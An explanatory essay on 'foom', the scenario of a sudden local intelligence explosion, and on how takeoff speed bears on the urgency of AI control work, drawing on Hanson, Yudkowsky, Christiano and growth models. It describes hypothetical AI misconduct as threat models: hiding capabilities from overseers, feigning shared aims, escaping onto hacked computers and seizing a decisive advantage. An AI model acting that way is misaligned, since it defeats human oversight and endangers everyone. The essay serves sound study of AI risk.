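# Foom: how a sudden intelligence explosion would change the urgency of AI control

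## What foom and gradual takeoff mean

Foom is a scenario in which one initially small project improves its AI so fast that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. It is an extreme case of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A gradual takeoff takes years, involves many companies and countries, and has large visible effects before any AI is overwhelmingly powerful. The difference bears on how urgent it is to work on AI control. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2017 that foom is the main reason for society to work on it now. His argument concerns AI control in the older, broad sense, which covers all work on keeping advanced AI doing what people intend and open to correction. Since about 2023, the phrase has also referred to one narrower research programme.

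### From Good's argument to the word "foom"

The idea is much older than the word "foom". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted the passage together with a proviso that people often drop. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention anyone need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

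Good's date was wrong, and his "unquestionably" is open to doubt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, or if the process runs short of something that smarter machines don't supply, such as data or computing power. Even if Good was right about the explosion, his argument doesn't specify how fast it would happen or whether the designing would be done by one machine or by thousands in rival laboratories.

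Those gaps were the subject of a debate in late 2008 between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which made "foom" a term. Their long series of blog posts was later collected in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, suggests that the word, which is not an acronym, imitates the sound of a substance expanding instantly to a huge volume. Hanson titled one of his posts "AI Go Foom", and on 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky used the same phrase for the "fast, local increase in capability" he expected. He used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "foom" to mean an AI far smarter than anything else around that could quickly deliver technology that would take people decades. He remarked that most critics object to the "fast" part, whereas Hanson objected to "local".

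Later retellings tend to omit that remark. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) presents Hanson as expecting gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. But in 2008 Hanson forecast that machine intelligence could soon make the world economy, which then doubled about every fifteen years, double every week to month (quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The participants in that debate disagreed about whether one small team could get far ahead of everyone else, but none of them predicted a slow transition.

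In the prototypical foom scenario, a team starts with an AI, a budget and computers that are all tiny on a global scale. The team finds a single change to the AI's architecture that makes it much better. Together, the team and the AI quickly find several related innovations, which improve the AI further. (In one variant, no discovery is needed, and the system simply grows past a threshold above which its abilities are out of all proportion to its size.) Everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less in the meantime. By the end of this short period, the AI is better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as innovation or theft (taking resources from others while stopping them from taking any back). It uses this advantage to gather resources until it has in effect taken over the world.

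Hanson's *What Core Argument?* (2008) tries to estimate how much growth this involves. He took Yudkowsky to mean that a single AI could go from unimportant to world-dominating in roughly a week, and guessed that this would require some sixty doublings of its capability, or one about every three hours. Hanson offered this figure as an objection. It is his estimate of what Yudkowsky's view implies, not a forecast by someone who believes in foom. Still, it shows that foom is a much stronger claim than "AI will be very capable". A person can expect machines much smarter than people to arrive soon, and expect a world full of them to innovate far faster than ours, and still think foom very unlikely.

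### Four properties in one word

The prototypical foom combines feedback (AI improves AI), speed, locality (one project gets far ahead of all others) and a lack of warning for anyone outside that project. Arguments about foom are often about only one of these features, and each can occur without the others.

Feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, but writers disagree about how much feedback the term requires. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, has sorted the definitions. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply the term to any feedback in which models' abilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic require full autonomy, meaning an AI that designs and develops its own successor.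 Cunningham records that Clark, writing alone in the same month, called full autonomy the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories merely begins to compound.

The "self" also doesn't have to be a single program. In 2008, Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in which AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure together form the loop. In that arrangement, the gains from one cycle must add to the capacity for further gains, and more AI participation in research doesn't by itself prove that they do.

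Because of this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if human labour and computing power stopped growing. They also reserve "intelligence explosion" for a mathematical limit in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is much stricter than the common usage, which includes any very fast growth driven by AI improving AI.

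Feedback loops in research are common, and they don't always produce explosive growth. Researchers in farming and semiconductors have always built on earlier findings, so the output of their research is also an input to it. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that these industries have needed ever more research effort just to keep growth stable. This feedback is publicly visible and runs through thousands of separate firms.

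Hanson forecast speed without locality. If the whole world economy doubled every month, with firms everywhere trading with and copying one another, the change would be far faster than anything in history, but no single project would have to dominate. A takeoff can also be fast without feedback. AISafety.info notes that a "hard" takeoff, meaning a fast and sudden one, does not require self-improvement, and that Yudkowsky now thinks human engineers may produce big enough leaps through ordinary improvements to AI before self-improvement begins. People often compare this to the atomic bomb, which went from not existing to destroying cities without any bomb helping to design the next.

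Our own species is the best example of locality without speed. By Alexander's round figure, about seven million years of intermediate steps separate humans from chimpanzees. By the end of them, one lineage had outgrown all the other animals without ever redesigning its own brain. Similarly, an AI project that pulled ahead over twenty years would be just as local as one that did so in a week. Either might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world despite opposition. But in the slow case, opponents would have twenty years to copy, regulate or sabotage the project.

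Unlike the other three, lack of warning depends on the people watching as well as on the AI. Even steady progress can take people by surprise if they are tracking the wrong measure. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while outsiders can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about improvement on some benchmark, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed, though the rate of progress is the same in both years. Nobody has a measure of AI ability that works like this IQ scale, but the argument doesn't depend on having one.

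In Alexander's account of a later debate, Yudkowsky's side describes two more ways AI could take people by surprise. Neither requires a jump in the underlying technology. First, regulation may keep useful but imperfect AI products off the market, so the public sees little until something arrives that needs no permit. Second, an AI may hide what it can do. If its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity, it has a reason to hide its abilities for a year. To outsiders, that would look like a disappointing year for AI.

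### How slow is gradual?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration alone. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, summarises his classes as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). These classes are awkward to apply because they leave a gap between days and months, where Yudkowsky's "weeks" would fall, and because foom as people usually describe it (hours to months) spans the fast and moderate classes.

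A worse problem is deciding when a takeoff starts and ends. AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence to an overwhelming one. *AI Takeoff*, an encyclopedia-style entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion has taken place, defines it as starting at a threshold of capability, often "human-level", and ending when the AI is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. Influence and capability need not rise together, so two people could agree about every event in a takeoff and still classify it differently.

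In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require a definition of human-level AI. The test uses world output, the total production of the world economy. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if it does not. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year one. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, though Alexander reports that he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

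"Slow" is a misleading label for this. On Alexander's figure, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year. In the first stage of Christiano's slow takeoff, output doubles in four years, which takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. In the later stage it doubles in one year, which takes 100 per cent. The economist William Nordhaus, in a paper that Cunningham includes in his survey, set the threshold for an economic "Singularity" at 20 per cent a year, so the first stage falls just short of the threshold and the later stage is five times the threshold. Christiano expects a gradual start, but AISafety.info reports that he also thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely".

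The same holds for other forecasts that are called gradual. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another post on Alexander's blog, discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In the model, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only a little higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

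AI Impacts applied Christiano's test to history, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Output figures for prehistory are necessarily rough, but if they are approximately right, the Industrial Revolution was not such a case, and a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first such doubling in about five thousand years.

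The test has limits that matter to anyone who wants to infer that a slow takeoff is safe. First, Christiano informally describes a slow takeoff as a continuous acceleration spread across the broader economy "or a large firm", so a single company could pull ahead of the world and the takeoff might still count as slow. Second, output can lag behind technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong essay, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part that is not, and observes that AI could advance steadily while total output hardly changes until AI is close to transformative. Suppose the AI part begins at one two-thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest stays constant. World output then rises by about half a per cent in the first year, 4 per cent in the second and 43 per cent in the third, and more than triples in the fourth. By Christiano's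 test this takeoff is fast, although the AI sector grew at a constant rate and anyone watching that sector rather than the total would have had several years' notice.

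## The argument from a sudden takeoff to urgent control work

Hanson's August 2017 argument starts with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are much more powerful than any one person, and in his view smarter too, yet people keep them largely under control. None has destroyed the world, and small organisations survive alongside big ones, which don't usually seize them. Outsiders also have some influence over organisations, and some share in the proceeds, through elections, boards of directors and voting shares.

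People keep companies in check through law, competition, social norms and politics. Most proposals for controlling AI rely on quite different means, such as kill switches, prior approval of an AI's actions, or motives designed to make it helpful. Hardly anyone approves a company's actions in advance or knows in detail what motivates it. If a firm harms someone, the victim can sue the firm and its owners, and can stop dealing with it. People it hasn't harmed may also shun it, because their own associates reward them for enforcing shared norms. Political coalitions may exclude it, and governments may then turn their policies against it.

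These checks give owners good reason to be careful. An owner who loses control of an organisation loses the money invested in it, and may also face lawsuits and retaliation. So owners look after their own internal controls, which the rest of society can mostly ignore. Hanson sees no obvious reason why AI ventures should be different. AI may harm outsiders in new ways, but people know so little about the design and motives of future systems that he would mostly wait and deal with such problems as they come up.

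He makes an exception for foom, which would leave nobody able to sue the system, compete with it or vote against it. Safety would then depend much more on the system's initial design, which would matter to everybody, not only to the system's owners. He therefore concludes that a low probability of foom can imply that working on AI control now is much less valuable to society.

Hanson allows one other motive for working on AI control now, which is that some people want today's humans to keep tight control over all later generations, biological or robotic. Each generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to the next. Old people can save for a comfortable retirement, but wills and contracts haven't let them go on ruling. Hanson thinks keeping such control would be very hard and isn't obviously worth doing. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* reproduces a later passage in which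 he likened such fears to worries about admitting too many foreigners or letting the young question inherited traditions, and concluded that they are much more about change in general than about AI.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied to Hanson in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* with a list of other reasons for urgency. But Hanson had some grounds for treating foom as the main one. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is Yudkowsky's organisation and was one of the first to work on the problem.

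Hanson's conclusion depends on how much early work is worth if there is no foom. If, to use invented numbers, the work is worth 100 with foom and 5 without it, then lowering the probability of foom from 20 per cent to 1 per cent lowers the work's expected value from 24 to about 6. But if the work is worth 50 without foom, the same change in probability lowers its expected value only from 60 to about 50. The no-foom value is small in Hanson's argument because he thinks the usual checks would keep working.

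### Whether an AI is like an organisation

A resemblance between companies and AI proves little by itself. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that Silicon Valley's fear of AI reflected its own capitalism. Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, answered that fusion power plants would resemble stars, which is no reason to think they will never exist. Hanson's claim is harder to dismiss because it is about a mechanism. He thinks the checks that restrain companies would also restrain AI, so the differences between companies and AI that matter are those that would stop the checks from working.

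Companies are smarter than people only at some things. Bostrom distinguished speed, quality and collective superintelligence, and AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* notes that companies come closest to the collective kind. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* illustrates the limits. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can divide the work. But if Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion.

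The same entry lists differences between companies and AIs that bear on Hanson's checks. Companies consist of people, whose own interests restrain what the company does. A manager who might go to prison has reason not to commit a crime even when it would profit the company, and employees would balk at a plan that killed them along with everyone else. An AI need not contain anyone with such interests.

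Companies also think no faster than the courts, regulators and rivals around them, since hiring more people doesn't speed up anybody's thoughts. Software might run much faster. In an illustration that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes, Yudkowsky imagines minds a million times as fast as ours. At that rate, a two-month lead over the next project would be worth about 167,000 years of thinking. (The lead in technology would be smaller, because research takes more than thinking.)

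A company can't copy its best employee or redesign the brains of its staff, and according to Arbital, companies that try to improve themselves tend to get bogged down in bureaucracy. An AI could run as many copies of itself as its computers could support, and could rewrite its own algorithms. Liron Shapira (2024) therefore calls companies only "mildly superintelligent" in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, his commentary on a debate with Hanson. A company that tried to overthrow a government would still have a limited number of employees, all thinking with human brains.

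Hanson answers that such differences matter little as long as many AIs have similar abilities. In the debate he pointed out that companies are already much better than their customers at designing products and advertisements, and that customers do well anyway because the companies compete. When Shapira described an AI manipulating everybody on the internet at once, Hanson replied that this might be a worry if there were only one such AI, but not if there were billions at similar levels.

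Hanson's *AI Risk, Again* (2023) considers what imperfect control might cost. Leaders of organisations take some of the gains that would otherwise go to owners, suppliers and customers, and Hanson treats these "rents" as a rough measure of how badly control works. Humans might pay higher rents to AIs that were faster, more competent and culturally stranger than human managers. He thinks humans could afford even doubled or quadrupled rents in a rich and growing economy. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each would be a small part of the world. He gives no evidence that the increase would stop at a factor of four.

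Hanson has better evidence that cleverness alone isn't the problem. Economists have a large literature on agency, the relationship between a principal and an agent they hire, whose knowledge and actions are partly hidden from them. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson notes that models in this literature typically assume agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet the principal's losses in these models are still only modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers, where it is far from obvious that choosing cleverer ones would leave the child worse off.

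The example is less reassuring than Hanson intends. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483, when the uncle who governed on his behalf took the throne as Richard III. Nobody could make his uncle keep to the arrangement, whereas most of the principal-agent literature assumes that somebody can enforce one. For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) searched that literature and consulted contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The vast majority of models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, but the feared accident is that an AI does something its owners never thought of.

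Hanson replied in the comments that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do. He argued that if the models missed a large share of real problems for that reason, economists would have had every incentive to fix the models. That is a fair defence of the literature as an account of human agents, but it isn't evidence about agents that the police can't overpower. Stuart Armstrong (2019) made this objection to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, arguing that nobody can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AIs. Carlier and Davidson think contracts with AIs would probably be enforceable if the AIs were about as smart as humans, or if other powerful AIs did the enforcing, but not after a very fast takeoff.

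So speed and copying undermine the analogy mainly when one AI has these advantages and those trying to restrain it don't. If rivals, courts and police forces all have equally fast AIs, Hanson's checks could still work. Even then, AIs would differ from companies in that they need not have humans inside them, so a world of AIs could keep the peace among themselves without protecting people.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), a rebuttal of *AI Risk, Again*, shows how easily the two sides talk past each other. Hanson had written that foom requires the leading project to keep rivals from using its key innovation, and requires the AI to coordinate its own enormous operations and to be an agent with goals rather than a mere tool. The rebuttal answers that a superintelligent AI could build a highly productive economy from scratch, would find coordinating itself easy compared with the other things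 it could do, and would be at most a small modification away from being an agent. Hanson commented that an AI is that far ahead of all the others only after foom, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. He is right on this point, because the first two answers describe an AI that is already superintelligent, and the dispute is about how it could become so.

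### One critical try

Yudkowsky connects foom with urgency through a different argument. Engineers normally make things safe by learning from failures, but in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he argues that this method breaks down once an AI is capable of killing everyone. People can run weaker systems, see what goes wrong and try again, but a bad enough error with a system that dangerous would leave nobody to learn from it. He calls the first use of a system at that level the "first critical try", and says most of the danger comes from having to get things right on that try.

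By his account, an AI is at the dangerous level if, for example, it can design self-replicating nanotechnology and pay an unwitting person to mix the ingredients. It also counts if it can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, defines the critical try more generally as the first point, if there is one, when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Foom would produce what he calls the unilateral case, in which a single AI could take over without help from others.

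Yudkowsky gives two reasons to doubt that solving the control problem on weaker systems first would be enough. First, developers can't train a lethal AI by letting it kill its operators and then penalising it. They have to train it under safe conditions, and its good behaviour must carry over to very different ones. Second, some problems may not exist in weaker systems at all. For example, an AI can't pretend to share its developers' aims until it is clever enough to think of doing so. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the problems of controlling a superintelligence would appear only after this kind of deception does.

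With foom, the interval between the last harmless version of an AI and the first lethal one might be days. Even if researchers could see from the harmless version exactly what was wrong, they would not have time to work out a solution. As Alexander explains in his account of Yudkowsky's debate with Christiano, they would have to prepare the whole theory in advance, without trial and error, so that it could be built into the first AI powerful enough to be lethal. They would need to persuade only one team, though, because whoever had that AI would control the outcome. Foom is therefore a reason both to start early and to focus on theory. The slower the takeoff, the more sense it makes to work instead on steering governments and companies.

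### The argument as a chain of premises

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether foom is likely, but their arguments fit into one chain:

1. AI that is good at AI research makes better AI, which is better still at AI research.
2. The resulting growth is faster than people and institutions can respond to.
3. It happens inside one project, and everyone else falls far behind.
4. If the resulting AI is out of control, nobody can correct the mistake.
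5. The outside world gets no warning sign early enough to act on.
6. Working out how to control such an AI takes years.

The work therefore has to start before the danger is visible. The case for starting now also depends on foom being possible fairly soon, since a foom in 2300 wouldn't make twenty years of research urgent today. It also depends on AI being dangerous unless somebody has deliberately made it safe.

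Feedback adds to the urgency only by giving a reason to expect growth that is very fast and, if the project with the best AI also gets the most help from it, local. A threshold in ability or a leap by human engineers could replace feedback without affecting the rest of the argument. People who doubt the feedback should think foom less likely, but they have no reason to be calmer about a foom with another cause.

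The speed of a takeoff matters only relative to how quickly others can respond. Shapira compares humanity to a species of tiger during the Industrial Revolution. The tigers had decades to adapt, but a species needs hundreds of thousands of years to adapt through its genes. Hanson answered that other animals had very poor means of monitoring threats and coordinating against them, whereas humans have institutions for doing so. If the takeoff were slow but the argument's other assumptions held, one project would pull irreversibly ahead over perhaps twenty years without outsiders noticing. That would still justify early work, but it is hard to believe, because twenty years is a long time to keep such a secret. A slower takeoff would probably also be less secret.

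For Hanson, locality is the most important premise because it removes outside checks, turning a problem for the AI's owners into a problem for everybody. If growth is equally fast but spread around the world, rivals with similar AIs can restrain any one of them, and most of his reason for urgency disappears. Yudkowsky still sees reason to hurry when ability spreads. He expects that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and in *AGI Ruin* this adds to the urgency because any of these projects could make the fatal mistake. He regards a deadline and a single critical try as separate threats to humanity, each terrible on its own.

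Yudkowsky's argument depends most on irreversibility. If people could always switch off a failed AI and repair it, they could learn from even a sudden, unannounced takeoff, and early work on control would be worth about as much as early safety work in any other dangerous industry. Hanson and Yudkowsky also give different reasons why a foom would be irreversible. In Hanson's version nobody is strong enough to undo what the AI has done, while in Yudkowsky's nobody is left alive to do so. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs locality less than Hanson's does. His reason also leaves open whether a gradual takeoff would have a critical try of its own.

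Lack of warning and long research times create urgency only in combination. Waiting for a warning sign is safe if the sign leaves enough time to finish the work. Suppose control needs ten years of research and a clear warning comes two years before the danger. Researchers must then do eight years of the work before the warning. If the warning came ten years ahead, or the research took a month, people could safely wait for the warning even in the case of foom, provided they then started the work in time.

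Some reasons to expect little warning don't assume the AI is already superintelligent. Another commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answered Hanson's question about why the owners wouldn't notice by saying that developers in 2023 had no good measure of what would make a model dangerous, and nothing that would automatically stop a training run if a model reached that point. This explains how early growth could go unnoticed in an ordinary, badly prepared company. But developers can build measures and automatic stops, so the commenter's point supports the premise only until they do.

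Estimates of how long the research would take are mostly guesswork. Yudkowsky suggests that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. Without it, he thinks they could work out which ideas were sound in about a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. Neither figure rests on data. Hanson questions whether people can learn much about controlling AI systems before those systems exist. If they can't, long research times are no reason to start early.

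A chain with this many links may look improbable for that reason alone. In the 2024 debate, Hanson put the probability of doom below 1 per cent on roughly these grounds. He listed seven things that must all happen:

- a weak system improves by many orders of magnitude;
- nobody monitors and stops it;
- its abilities become broad;
- it has goals and acts on them;
- it no longer serves its makers;
- its values have drifted from theirs;
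- no other AI notices and opposes it.

As an illustration, Shapira gives each of the seven an even chance. If they are independent, the chance of all seven is 1 in 128, or about 0.8 per cent.

Shapira objected that anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Avoiding foom could also be divided into many steps, starting with excellent security at every laboratory and regulators who call a halt at the right moments. His stronger objection was that the seven steps are not independent. Suppose the first still has an even chance, but each of the others has an 80 per cent chance given those before it. The chance of all seven is then about 13 per cent, roughly seventeen times as high as if each had an independent even chance.

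Hanson accepted that the steps might be correlated, but asked what underlying event would make them happen together. Shapira answers that the rapid improvement itself would. If a system has improved by orders of magnitude and has goals that conflict with human values, monitoring has probably already failed somewhere. This makes the later steps more believable only to someone who already accepts the first, and the oldest reason for accepting it is Good's argument.

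## When self-improvement speeds itself up

Good assumed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an explosion. Whether that happens depends on how much a better AI adds to research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined these factors by setting the rate at which a system's intelligence increases equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI supplies most of the effort, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but growth slows if recalcitrance rises fast enough. This ratio helps to organise an argument, but it is close to a definition, and almost any course of events would fit it.

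In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wanted theories that historical evidence could contradict. He asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to improve its algorithms or get more computing power. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

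Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge late, when fission products break down. If the other neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback process depends on both how much each round adds and how long each round takes.

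Yudkowsky described what different values of k would mean for AI. If k is well below 1, the easy discoveries run out, and millions of artificial John von Neumanns achieve only a little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of a world economy that already grows exponentially, which is roughly the view he attributed to Hanson. Foom corresponds to a k far above 1 with short rounds, as when an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

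His evidence for high returns comes partly from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder to get. But this is evidence about natural selection, and engineers may see different returns.

### The equation for research

A reaction with a constant k grows exponentially, so each doubling takes as long as the last. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether successive doublings in AI would take less and less time. They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 and apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one simple measure, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model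 from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year.

The model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay the same. If a harvest has an elasticity of 0.5 to fertiliser, 1 per cent more fertiliser gives about half a per cent more grain. In a formula like Jones's, the elasticities are the exponents:

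rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The rate of improvement is how much A rises in a year. L is the amount of research labour. If λ (lambda) is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is less than 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The number β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers and a β of 0.5, the growth rate halves every time A quadruples. Growth stays steady only if L keeps rising, as it has in farming and semiconductors. Progress by a fixed group of human researchers would speed up indefinitely only if the exponent on A were above 1, which means that β would be negative and each discovery would make later ones much easier. Studies of software and AI algorithms that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimate that β is not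 negative.

### Adding AI to the research staff

The situation changes once AI helps with the research. Better algorithms now raise AI ability, and greater ability raises the rate at which people and machines find better algorithms. To get the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along it. They then add the effect that A already had in Jones's equation:

total elasticity = (1−β) + (effect of algorithms on ability) × (effect of ability on the rate of improvement)

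Growth accelerates on its own only if the total is above 1. At exactly 1, A grows exponentially. Below 1, growth slows unless people keep adding labour or computing power.

In an example with invented numbers, β is 0.6, so the first term is 0.4. If algorithms that are 1 per cent better raise ability by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more ability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8 per cent, the loop adds another 0.4. The total is 0.8, and growth slows down even though AI is helping to improve AI. If AI were twice as useful to researchers, 1 per cent more ability would raise the rate of improvement by 1.6 per cent. The loop would then add 0.8, the total would be 1.2, and growth would speed up by itself. Because both cases involve feedback, people could disagree for years about which one they are in.

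The condition becomes simpler if AI does all the research. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in Jones's equation gives A^λ × A^(1−β), which is A^(1+λ−β). This exponent is above 1 if λ is larger than β, which means λ/β is above 1. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson called this ratio r. It compares the productivity of extra researchers with the growing difficulty of the work. When growth is steady, r also equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can try to estimate it from historical data.

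Eth and Davidson thought r was more likely than not to be above 1. A follow-up model by Davidson and Thomas Houlden let it range from about 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could either slow down quickly or accelerate sharply. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their estimates also fall on both sides of 1, and they warn that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect. The historical evidence therefore doesn't rule out an explosion in AI software, but it is not a strong reason to expect one.

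### How quickly the doublings shorten

Even if the total elasticity, E, is above 1, the acceleration may be slow. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. The table uses this rule and assumes the first doubling takes one year.

| Total elasticity | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Time until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
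| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 3.5 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

The last column is the sum of an endless series of ever shorter doubling times. At an elasticity of 1.2, the series is 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 and so on, which adds up to about 7.7. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true by the date this sum gives.

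At an elasticity of 1.2, AI progress sustains its own acceleration, but a thousandfold improvement still takes almost six years. At 1.5, the first ten doublings take more than three years, and all the remaining ones would fit into the next 39 days. During those first three years, anyone with access to the figures could see each doubling take less time than the last. Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky's view implied sixty doublings in a week. At an elasticity of 1.5, that would require the first doubling to take only about two days.

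A higher elasticity would make the change more abrupt, but only up to a limit in the version of the model where AI does all the research. If λ is at most 1 and β is above zero, the exponent 1+λ−β stays below 2. Even at 2, if the first doubling took a year, all later doublings together would take another year. However, this version counts only the number of AI researchers. If each of them also became more talented, the loop could be stronger and the limit might not hold.

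The pace at the start may matter more than the elasticity. If a laboratory went from a thousand human researchers to the equivalent of a hundred thousand almost overnight, and λ were 0.5, research would immediately become ten times as fast, and all the times in the table would shrink to a tenth. A would become infinite after about four months at an elasticity of 1.5, and after about nine months at 1.2. The most plausible route to foom in these equations is such a jump, followed by a loop strong enough to keep the acceleration going. So it matters whether AI replaces researchers all at once or one task at a time.

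### What could weaken the loop

The table also assumes that the elasticity stays constant. It would probably fall once further progress required something that better algorithms couldn't supply. Human judgement is an obvious candidate. If AI agents can write and run experiments but only people can tell which ones are worth running, extra agents soon add little.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the system. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, improving one of them can cut the total by at most half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress will probably come in "growth spurts". They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at work that computers can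 check, such as optimising code, while its wider abilities progress much more slowly.

Data might be another limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data, including better-filtered web text and expensive material made for the later stages of training. Filtering gives a one-time gain, but AI could help produce new training material. Other researchers, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, think that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have. If so, a data shortage would matter less.

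Training compute, the computing power used to build a model, may be harder to do without. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either A or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute stays at 100 units, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it further has no effect.

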